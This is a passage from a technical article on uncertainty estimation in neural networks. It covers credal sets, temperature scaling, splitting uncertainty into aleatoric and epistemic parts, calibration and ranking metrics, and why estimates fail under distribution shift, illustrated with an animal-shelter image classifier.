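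Credal sets allow more cautious decisions than averaging does. Suppose nine of ten networks give "cat" 95% and the tenth gives it 5%. The average is 86%, so the expected loss from answering "cat" at the shelter is 1.4, less than the 2.5 for handing the photograph to the fallible member of staff. But under the tenth network's prediction, the expected loss from answering "cat" is 9.5, so someone who minimises the worst case would hand the photograph over. The drawback of this rule is that one badly trained network can force a handover, however many others give a different answer.

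A credal set takes at least as much computation as the ensemble it is built from. Van Katwyk and Bergen trained three models on 45,730 protein measurements. A network with dropout and a variance output took about 6 minutes, an ensemble of five such networks took 30, and a credal set of four Bayesian networks took 45.

### Temperature scaling

A much simpler correction leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predicted probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before they are converted to probabilities, using the *T* that best fits some held-out labelled examples. A *T* above 1 makes all the predictions less confident. With two classes and *T* = 2, a forecast of 95% becomes 81%, 99% becomes 91%, and 50% stays at 50%. Temperature scaling takes almost no computation and never changes the predicted label.

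Temperature scaling can be all that Chow's rule needs on familiar data, since that rule uses only total uncertainty. But the scaling applies the same factor to every input, so it cannot show why a forecast is uncertain. The average forecasts for B and C are both 50% at any temperature. The network remains more confident about photograph D than about the tabby, because with two classes the scaling never changes how photographs rank by confidence. If a network is overconfident only on dim pictures, a single factor will leave it overconfident on those, underconfident on bright ones, or both.

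Scaling each member of the ensemble separately does not help either. At *T* = 2, the predictions of the networks that disagree on C move to 81% and 19%. The epistemic part drops from 0.714 bits to 0.306 and the aleatoric part rises by the same amount, although the networks have no new information about the breed. Labels for photographs like C would not show which estimates were right, because the average prediction is 50% with or without scaling.

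### Training a separate part for each kind

The familiar way to learn noise in regression has a flaw that has prompted some of the newer designs. A network outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² and minimises, for each example with true value *y*,

(*y* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*² + ½ log *σ*².

If the network's estimate of a dog's weight is off by 4 kg, this loss is lowest at *σ*² = 16, whether the scales were faulty or the training data didn't include the breed. The output meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty can therefore include errors that more data would fix. Van Katwyk and Bergen cite work by Seitzer and colleagues (2022) that found aleatoric uncertainty was overestimated in this way where networks fitted the data badly.

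Van Katwyk and Bergen's own system, HybridFlow, estimates the noise with a separate model. They first train a normalising flow, a network that learns the distribution of outcomes for each input by reshaping a simple distribution in reversible steps. The variance of samples from the flow is the aleatoric estimate. A second network, which uses dropout, then makes the prediction and supplies the epistemic estimate. They tested HybridFlow on estimating distances in indoor photographs, with 795 images for training and 654 for testing.

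Compared with a single network trained on the loss above, HybridFlow cut the calibration error of the aleatoric estimate from 4.42 to 0.68, and that of the total from 3.07 to 0.46. The error of the epistemic estimate rose from 2.98 to 4.14, but this change is hard to interpret because measured distances contain noise, and an interval that leaves noise out should miss some of them. Training took 36 hours instead of 25. The results are good evidence that HybridFlow estimates total uncertainty better on familiar scenes, but weaker evidence that it separates the two kinds cleanly. The flow learned from the same 795 images, so its variance may partly reflect what it had not learned, and the researchers kept adjusting the flow while they trained the predictor.

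Two related systems for classifying text train the aleatoric estimate on human disagreement. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts readable concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then the overall label. Five small output heads on a fixed language model predict the concepts, and the variance between their predictions is the epistemic estimate. For the aleatoric estimate, another head learns to predict how much the human annotators disagreed.

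On restaurant reviews, this head's output had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. (A rank correlation is 1 when two scores rank all the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The comparison is uneven because only the new head had trained on the annotators' disagreement. Without this head, the system's score fell to 0.356, and a version that learned noise from single labels reached 0.523. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra labels. The "unknown" share is also an odd measure of disagreement, since it is highest when all the annotators agree that a review gives no information about, say, how noisy the restaurant is.

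*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) also trains a head for epistemic uncertainty. This head predicts the size of the model's errors, while the aleatoric head predicts the entropy of the annotators' answers. The heads share no trainable weights, and neither head's loss affects the other. On five text datasets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods such as ensembles and dropout.

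Part of that low correlation comes from a penalty that pushes the estimates apart during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23, still far below that of the standard methods. Low correlation doesn't show that the estimates are useful, since two columns of random numbers also have it. A better test is whether each estimate tracks what it should. On two question-answering datasets where the researchers derived each question's ambiguity from a text corpus, the aleatoric estimate's correlation with ambiguity was 0.42 to 0.45, about twice the figure for ensembles. The epistemic estimate's correlation with errors across the five datasets was modestly higher than that of ensembles, at 0.33 to 0.38 compared with 0.26 to 0.31.

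The epistemic estimate also worsened less than ensembles did on ambiguous questions. Its AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.76 on the clearest questions to 0.65 on the most ambiguous, while the AUROC for ensembles fell from 0.73 to 0.53. AUROC here is the probability that a method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, and 0.5 is chance.

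These heads do not learn quite what the definitions describe, however. If the annotators split evenly and the model correctly forecasts 50%, its error against any single label is still one half, and more data would not reduce it. An epistemic head trained on errors will therefore pick up aleatoric uncertainty too. The aleatoric head has a different problem. On one of the question-answering datasets, answers with a low epistemic and a high aleatoric estimate were right 83% of the time, compared with 76% when both were low. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues suggest sending the first group, the ambiguous cases, to a person, but a system that did this to prevent errors would use staff time on its most accurate group. Annotator disagreement may be worth knowing about for other reasons, but here it does not measure how much aleatoric uncertainty contributes to the chance of a wrong answer.

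Both designs need several human labels per example, and their main experiments used test data from the same collections as the training data. A head trained to predict errors on restaurant reviews is itself a network with limited training data, and nothing in its design ensures that it will output a high value for a legal contract.

### Choosing the measure for the task

Once a method has produced a set of predictions, we still need to choose a formula for splitting their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Like Bickford Smith and colleagues, Hofman and colleagues treat uncertainty as expected loss, in this case the loss of the average forecast. Each loss function therefore gives a different split. The log loss gives the entropy split. The Brier loss, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, gives a variance split summed over the classes. The zero-one loss only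 counts wrong labels.

The versions can differ sharply. Here are the epistemic parts for photograph C and for the earlier case where two networks gave "cat" 55% and two gave it 99%:

| Loss | Photograph C | Networks at 55% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 0.714 | 0.241 |
| Brier | 0.405 | 0.097 |
| Zero-one | 0.45 | 0 |

Hofman and colleagues also prove that total uncertainty, computed with the loss used to score the predictions, is the best guide to which predictions to withhold. Total uncertainty is the expected loss, so keeping the predictions where it is lowest gives the lowest average loss, however many are kept. With two classes, the choice of loss doesn't change the order, because all three totals rise as the average forecast approaches 50%, but with three classes it can. Suppose the shelter adds a class for rabbits, and one photograph gets 50% cat, 50% dog and 0% rabbit while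 another gets 60%, 20% and 20%. The second has higher entropy (1.37 bits against 1), but the first is more likely to get a wrong label (50% against 40%). A shelter that wants to minimize wrong labels should therefore withhold the first.

On the image datasets that Hofman and colleagues show, using the zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label reached good accuracy with the fewest labels. They explain that this measure is high only when the networks prefer different labels, so no labeling effort goes to refining a probability when that would leave the answer unchanged. This advantage depends on the system having to answer. If it can also hand photographs over, refining such a probability may be worth the extra labeling.

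Mutual information, the epistemic score based on the log loss, was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs in tests by Hofman and colleagues. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and measured how well each epistemic score separated its test pictures from those of other datasets. With an ensemble, and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 0.860 for the log-loss version, 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. With photographs of house numbers, the values were 0.872, 0.868 and 0.776. The log and Brier versions are close enough that either would probably serve, but the zero-one version discards useful information about confidence. Hofman and colleagues caution that the AUROC depends on the kind of shift tested as well as the quality of the measure, so the ranking may not hold for blurred pictures or for classes closer to the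 familiar ones.

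## How to test the estimates under shift

To find errors like the one on photograph D before deployment, developers have to compare the system's uncertainty estimates with something outside the model. The available comparisons differ for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### What each estimate can be compared with

Developers can check total uncertainty by comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right, which takes only one correct label per photograph.

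Testing estimates of aleatoric uncertainty requires several labels per image, because a single label doesn't show how likely the other labels were. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. If 35 of 50 people call a blurred animal a cat, 70% is a reasonable estimate of the true probability of that label. But people may also disagree because some of them don't know the breed, even when the image itself is clear. Hofman and colleagues use such labels in their *probly* benchmark and set this problem aside by treating the annotators as part of the process that generates the data.

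Researchers cannot directly observe epistemic uncertainty to check estimates of it. With enough labels, they can calculate how much worse a prediction is than the best possible one, but this measures only the error the model happened to make. If the model guessed an unfamiliar breed correctly by luck, its measured uncertainty would be zero. Researchers therefore test the estimates on artificial data for which they know the answer, or on proxy tasks such as out-of-distribution detection.

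### Calibration error and ranking

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model names the breeds of 1,000 dogs. It gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and it gives the other 400 with 60% confidence and gets 45% right. The error is

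0.6 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15.

Lowering every confidence by 15 points, to 80% and 45%, would easily bring this to zero. So would stating 66% for every dog, since the model is right about 660 of the 1,000. But a model that states 66% for every dog is as useless as the diagnostic tool that gives every patient the overall rate of the disease, because its confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check.

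A ranking test shows the difference. The AUROC for detecting errors, with ties counted as half, is 0.69 for the original model both before and after the 15-point correction, but 0.5, or chance, for the model that always outputs 66%.

In practice, a method can also improve calibration without improving ranking. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on image classification. On ImageNet, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation had much lower calibration error than an ordinary network but were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

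Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If nearly all of a model's confidences lie between 95% and 100%, equal-width bins group them together, and the model can score well merely because its average confidence matches its accuracy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using twenty bins that each hold 5% of the predictions.

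Calibration error is an average over a population, which is a more serious problem that no choice of bins fixes. The shelter's earlier classifier had a calibration error of zero on its mixture of bright and dim photographs, but 0.30 in winter, when all the photographs were dim.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore checked reliability at several scales. They applied eight techniques to readings from optical pulse sensors, like those in smartwatches, to detect an irregular heartbeat and estimate blood pressure. They measured reliability over the whole test set, among predictions with similar uncertainty, and within groups formed by some other property. The best technique changed with the metric and the scale, and the finer checks revealed behaviour that did not show up in the global figures. Bench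 and colleagues argue that the finer scale matters more in medicine, where a diagnosis may rest on one or a few measurements. The shelter could similarly report reliability separately for dim and bright photographs, but someone would first have to think of grouping them by brightness.

### A test procedure

To show how the estimates change as inputs move away from the training data, a test needs several kinds of data:

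| Test data | Question | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out familiar data | How good are the estimates to begin with? | Accuracy, calibration error, AUROC for detecting errors |
| The same data, corrupted in steps | Does confidence fall as accuracy falls? | The same three figures at every step |
| New sites, devices or periods | Do the estimates hold up under changes that nobody designed? | The same three figures for each site, device or period |
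| Classes absent from training | Does uncertainty rise when every available label is wrong? | AUROC for telling these inputs from familiar ones, and the share the system would still answer |

Developers should finalize every adjustable setting, including temperatures and thresholds, before they look at the shifted data. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, it was the best method at detecting ImageNet pictures corrupted at the second of five severity levels. But it was also the only one trained to detect corruption at that level, and its advantage disappeared at the third.

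Graded corruptions can give very different results on different datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues list *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 benchmark of predictive uncertainty under dataset shift by Ovadia and colleagues, among the studies that first exposed weaknesses in the estimates. Their own results on CIFAR-10 agreed. As the corruption grew, the model made more errors and the estimates became worse at detecting them. On ImageNet, however, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant, even though accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25% at the highest severity. They suggest that ImageNet's wide range of natural images may explain the difference.

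The ImageNet result is encouraging, but it concerns ranking. A system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 80% also needs that confidence to fall far enough as the images get worse. Mucsányi and colleagues found that calibration also held up on ImageNet, but they compared it at the mildest level of corruption, where the model was still fairly accurate. Their rankings of methods also differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of thirteen tasks, so a developer can't safely assume that the best method on small images will also be the best on large ones.

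Synthetic corruptions are easy to grade, but they may not resemble the changes a system will encounter in use. Christensen and colleagues tested both synthetic and real shifts in their study of segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure in a medical image. For lung scans, they added blur, noise and contrast changes. For photographs of the retina, they trained on images from one make of camera and tested on images from two others. They also cropped the photographs so that the eye's features were about the same size across cameras, because otherwise a method could have detected the new cameras from size alone.

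As a second precaution in that study, Christensen and colleagues chose carefully how to turn a map of uncertain pixels into one score per image. Uncertainty tends to lie along outlines, so a large nodule has more of it than a small one, and averaging over the image may flag every large nodule as unfamiliar. They divided the uncertainty by the length of the outline instead, which worked best on the lung scans.

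Calibration error adds little for unknown classes, because every answer is wrong and the error is just the average confidence. More useful measures are how well the uncertainty separates these inputs from familiar ones and how many of them the system would still answer at its chosen threshold. Hofman and colleagues also distinguish near from far cases. For a network trained on ImageNet, their near cases are other object classes that are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and their far cases are textures and wildlife photographs.

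Keeping the results separate matters because an average can be far from every result that went into it. In a wine test described later, one method had an AUROC of 0.98 for one set of unfamiliar inputs and 0.53 for another. The average, about 0.76, would suggest a mediocre detector, but the method was nearly perfect on the first set and barely better than chance on the second.

Developers should also train each model more than once. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranked fourteen methods by the quality of their epistemic estimates on a set of MRI images, then repeated the training with different random starts and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.02, so choosing the best method from a single run would have been almost the same as choosing at random.

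### Aleatoric estimates against human labels

Mucsányi and colleagues measured human disagreement on ImageNet as the entropy of the labels that several annotators gave each picture. For almost every method, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and this disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The highest possible value is somewhat below 1 because many pictures tie. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to human disagreement, as a purely epistemic estimate should be.

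Medical images allow a finer comparison, since several specialists can outline the same structure. Christensen and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty, pixel by pixel, with the variance across four or five such outlines. In the lung scans, however, the radiologists disagreed mainly about whether there was a nodule, and less about where its edge was, so a method could do well on these scans without learning much about ambiguous edges.

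### Epistemic estimates against a known answer

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built data for which they could calculate the epistemic uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables, such as the chemical measurements of wines, and replaced the outcomes. They computed the new outcomes with a random function drawn from a known distribution, then added noise of known size. Because they knew the distribution, they could work out which functions were still plausible given a model's training sample.

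Their main target is the expected squared error of the model's prediction, measured against these plausible functions. Suppose the training data leave two equally plausible values for the average weight of a certain kind of dog, 10 kg and 14 kg. If the model predicts 15 kg, its expected squared error is (5² + 1²)/2 = 13. Of this, 4 is the variance of the two plausible values, and 9 is the square of the 3 kg gap between the prediction and their average, 12 kg. An ensemble whose members all predict 15 kg would estimate this error as zero.

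Wizgall and colleagues combined the 13 tables with three families of functions, four kinds of noise and two ways of covering the inputs with training data, which gave 312 tasks. They ran 17 methods on each task with ten random starts. The average rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods that use Gaussian processes did best on both. One was a version of SNGP, the single-pass design that roughly preserves distances between inputs. Evidential networks were among the worst.

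Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than the full expected error. In the dog example, the methods estimated the spread of 4 better than the full expected error of 13. The rest of the error comes from a prediction that is off target even though the networks agree, which is what makes photograph D dangerous.

The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across tables and function families, though methods did better when the true function came from a distribution like the one they assumed. The experiments only tested predicting numbers from tables, so the same methods may not perform best on photographs.

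For images, Paplhám and colleagues use repeated human labels to calculate what they call regret, the expected loss of a prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible one. If 35 of 50 people label an animal a cat and the other 15 label it a dog, the answer "dog" is wrong 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time, so answering "dog" has a regret of 40 points. A good epistemic score should be high for such predictions. This approach works with real pictures, but the repeated labels they used belong to familiar test images, so it shows how well a score finds avoidable errors only on those. To measure this under shift, a developer would have to collect many labels for shifted images.

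### How proxy tasks mislead

Out-of-distribution detection is the most common proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for this task is the ratio of how common an input is in the unfamiliar data to how common it is in the familiar data, which doesn't depend on the correct label. The proxy seems natural because a model knows least about inputs unlike its training data, but the model can still predict well on some of them. If the shelter's model labels a dim photograph of a tabby correctly and with the right probability, the regret is zero, yet the detection test counts a low uncertainty score for that photograph as a miss.

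The ranking of the fourteen methods depended on the task used to test them. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of near cases, and 0.04 with that for far cases. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from two random starts had a correlation of 0.93. The correlations were higher on photographs of faces labelled with apparent ages, at 0.64 for near cases and 0.47 for far cases, so detection is sometimes an informative proxy for regret.

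The wine test by Wizgall and colleagues shows that the choice of unfamiliar data can determine which method ranks best. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. Most red wines differ so much chemically from white ones that a simple measure of distance from the training data separates the two with an AUROC of 0.98. The Gaussian-process methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best also ranked near the top on this test.

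The researchers then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The colours still differed detectably, since a classifier trained on both could separate them with an AUROC of 0.95. An ordinary ensemble now did best of the 17 methods, at 0.67, while the two that had tracked the true uncertainty best fell to 0.53 and 0.55. Someone using only the second test would have rejected these two methods despite their having the best epistemic estimates, and without that test might have relied on them to catch unfamiliar wines that they miss.

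Detection tests are still useful when the goal is to detect unknown classes, as when the shelter mainly wants to notice rabbits. But it is a mistake to treat their results as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in general.

Choosing which examples to label is another common proxy. The *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues covers this task along with abstention and out-of-distribution detection, and the results differ sharply across the three. A single ordinary network was highly competitive for abstention on ImageNet, but deep ensembles and some credal-set methods clearly beat it at detecting far out-of-distribution inputs.

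In the label-selection test, each model started with 1,000 labelled examples and selected 1,000 more to be labelled in each of nine or ten rounds. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that selected the examples whose two most likely classes were closest in probability. Most of the specialised methods didn't beat random selection. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they are better predictors. Even with randomly selected examples, they matched the ordinary network with its best selection rule.

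Total uncertainty was better than epistemic uncertainty for choosing which examples to label on the tabular data, and at least as good on CIFAR-10. This conflicts with earlier image experiments by Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, in which epistemic measures worked best. Epistemic uncertainty can do worse even without estimation error. When Paplhám and colleagues chose examples by the true regret, the results were still generally worse than with the ordinary entropy of the same network's prediction, and on most of their datasets no better than with random selection. A model may be badly wrong about a very unusual photograph, but labelling it helps little if no similar photograph arrives later. An epistemic estimate can therefore be accurate and still do poorly at label selection, and a good detection result does not show that it is accurate.

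### Testing whether the two estimates are separate

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates may be measuring the same thing even if both do well on some task. For instance, total uncertainty rises with both kinds of uncertainty, so it would correlate with each without distinguishing them. Two estimates are entangled when they fail to vary separately, and researchers have tested for this in several ways.

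The simplest test is to check whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank inputs in the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues ran it on twelve methods that produce both estimates through the entropy split. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the split fails in practice.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that even perfect estimates would be correlated if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties were, as when blurred photographs mostly show unfamiliar breeds. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this and calculated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet was at most 0.45, but they used the models' own epistemic estimates, and errors in those could make the figure too low. Paplhám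 and colleagues used human labels and found a correlation of 0.87 between the true components on CIFAR-10H, so a correlation of 0.93 between the estimates seems much weaker evidence against them.

With artificial data, one can subtract the true correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the correlation between their estimates. Wizgall and colleagues call the difference excess entanglement. An ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, which was 0.07 below the true value when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible functions and 0.10 above it when defined as the full expected error. Evidential networks had an excess of 0.15 or 0.35, depending on the definition. The methods that best separated the two uncertainties did not track their true values most closely.

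De Jong and colleagues instead change one uncertainty and see whether the estimate of the other moves. In their first experiment, they train the same model on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data increase, and the aleatoric one should stay put. In the second, they randomly change the labels of a growing share of the training examples. Now the aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic one should stay put. They use the fall in accuracy as the measure of how much uncertainty each change added, and combine four correlations into one error:

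¼ × (|ρ(*a*, noise) − 1| + |ρ(*e*, data) − 1| + |ρ(*a*, data)| + |ρ(*e*, noise)|),

where *a* and *e* are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and "noise" and "data" stand for the fall in accuracy in the corresponding experiment. A perfect pair of estimates has an error of 0.

For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests, with a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the amount of data and about 0.02 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also correlated strongly with the effect of the amount of data (0.95 in absolute value). A single correlation between the two estimates could not have shown that only the aleatoric estimate failed.

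Most developers start from a pretrained network, and the results were worse for these networks. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet network on CIFAR-10. Each estimate responded to the change it should have ignored with a correlation above 0.9, and the combined error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, independently found more entanglement with pretrained networks. Their method divides epistemic uncertainty among the classes. When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian one, the sum of the class scores reacted less to added label noise than mutual information did. With a pretrained network, both measures got substantially worse.

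These experiments are limited as tests because they compare averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good separation there may not carry over to single inputs. Label noise also makes learning harder, since the same number of examples provides less information when many are mislabeled, so a small rise in the epistemic estimate could be correct. Correlations also ignore the size of changes, so an estimate that consistently moves in the right direction by tiny amounts still scores highly.

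Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods for segmentation on three medical datasets, with five random starts each. For nearly all combinations, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help.

Their test of entanglement asks whether the theoretically right estimate does better at a task than the wrong one. For example, epistemic uncertainty should beat aleatoric uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar images. They convert the ratio of the two scores into an angle:

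Δ = (arctan(right / wrong) − 45°) / 45°.

If the epistemic estimate has an AUROC of 0.80 and the aleatoric one 0.60, Δ is 0.18. If they do equally well, Δ is 0, whether both are excellent or useless. Christensen and colleagues therefore use Δ only to compare methods on the same task, and they look at performance separately. For most methods and tasks, the right estimate for the task did better than the other. An ensemble of five ordinary networks ranked best overall on both performance and Δ, ahead of much more elaborate combinations. But detection of unfamiliar images still depended partly on the choice of aleatoric method, which should not happen if the two estimates are separate.

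Having two estimates matters for graceful degradation only if it leads to better decisions than having one. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, for a system that must limit both its errors and its regret while answering as often as possible, the best rule is a threshold on a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, so a system that knows both can in principle do better. On most of their datasets, the true risk and the regret rank the images so similarly that one score is nearly enough, and those datasets can't be used to test whether a second would help. On the two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate.

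## Why estimates fail away from the training data

Suppose two classifiers give the same probabilities for every photograph of the breeds in the training data but opposite ones for hairless cats, which the data do not include. Both fit the data equally well, so there is no basis in the data for choosing between them. Any prediction for a hairless cat, and any estimate of that prediction's uncertainty, therefore depends on assumptions built into the model.

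A milder version of this problem exists even for familiar inputs. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that a forecaster can toss one coin many times, but a training set normally has at most one label for any exact input, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Learning therefore requires assuming that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. Close to the training data, developers can check that assumption against held-out labels. Further away they have no such labels, and different models extend the assumption in very different ways.

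### Confidence that grows with distance

Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw score of every class is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this structure leads to extreme confidence.

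Almost any input, multiplied by a growing number α, eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every class score changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear part, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 100%. For example, if the score for "dog" gains 0.1 on the score for "cat" with each unit of α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 95% at α = 30 and above 99.99% at α = 100. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 only doubles the α at which the network reaches each of these values.

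The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how large α can get. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident about them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. After they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

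Real pictures gave less extreme results. The same network's average confidence was 95% on its own test pictures, 80% on house numbers and about 75% on three other sets of unfamiliar pictures. This drop was far too small, since every label the network gave to a house number was wrong.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes less certain far from its training data. Each training example adds to the class scores by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero and the probabilities are nearly equal, as Hein and colleagues also proved. Of two models trained on the same data, one can therefore be almost certain about a distant input while the other is almost maximally unsure, purely because of how they are built.

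Extra training can lower a ReLU network's confidence on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues also trained one on noise images, penalizing high confidence on them and on slightly altered versions of them. Average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the familiar pictures. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training data, it stayed at 76%. The training reduces confidence on images that resemble noise, so it does little for a picture of an unfamiliar breed of cat.

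In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) dispute the general belief that networks become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, including drawings and sketches of familiar objects. The easier it was to tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction a network could make without using its input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

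Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output therefore moves toward what the network's fixed internal constants would produce without any input. They observed this weakening in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and supported the explanation with a proof for a simplified kind of network.

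This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues stretch an input without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches, which is closer to what the shelter will meet. However, Kang and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets, which can hide a minority of confident errors. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network), and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

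A network that drifts towards the constant prediction is also only as cautious as that prediction. If 90% of the shelter's training photographs show dogs, the constant is "dog" with 90% confidence. The expected loss from answering would then be 1, compared with 2 for handing over to a faultless expert, so the system would label a completely unfamiliar animal as a dog. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that the constant leads to a safe action. In one design, the network predicts a reward for each possible answer: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignored its input would predict 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every label, so abstaining would have the highest predicted reward.

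### Features the network never learned

A classifier is trained only to separate its own classes, so it may not learn what separates them from everything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then gave it images of dogs, its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis method, which relies on distance from the training classes, therefore detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

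A network can train successfully and still learn only the features its task requires. For example, it can tell a cat from a truck without any of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Similarly, if floppy ears help to separate dogs from cats in the shelter's photographs, a network may label a lop-eared rabbit "dog" with high confidence. All four networks in the ensemble trained on the same task, so they may have learned the same incomplete set of features. If so, they will agree on the rabbit's label.

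Larger networks learn more features, but this does not eliminate the problem. To test how well a network's representations separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on representations of both. A real detector lacks this advantage because it is not trained on the unfamiliar pictures. Using representations from a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of new object classes.

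A detector may be unable to pick out the useful features even when they are present. Li and colleagues chose the features that best separated ImageNet from one particular unfamiliar dataset, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen to detect the difficult object classes made the method worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. The best choice of features depends on which unfamiliar data the detector will receive, and developers usually don't know that in advance.

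Scores based on the network's confidence also have trouble distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar but ambiguous pictures with unfamiliar ones, confidence-based scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, such scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across fourteen networks.

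Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which leaves ambiguity out, would not solve this. As familiar data accumulate, a Bayesian model's uncertainty about its parameters shrinks, and with unlimited data only a single setting remains. Its epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted pictures into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, its ability to detect unfamiliar pictures declined towards that of an ordinary network.

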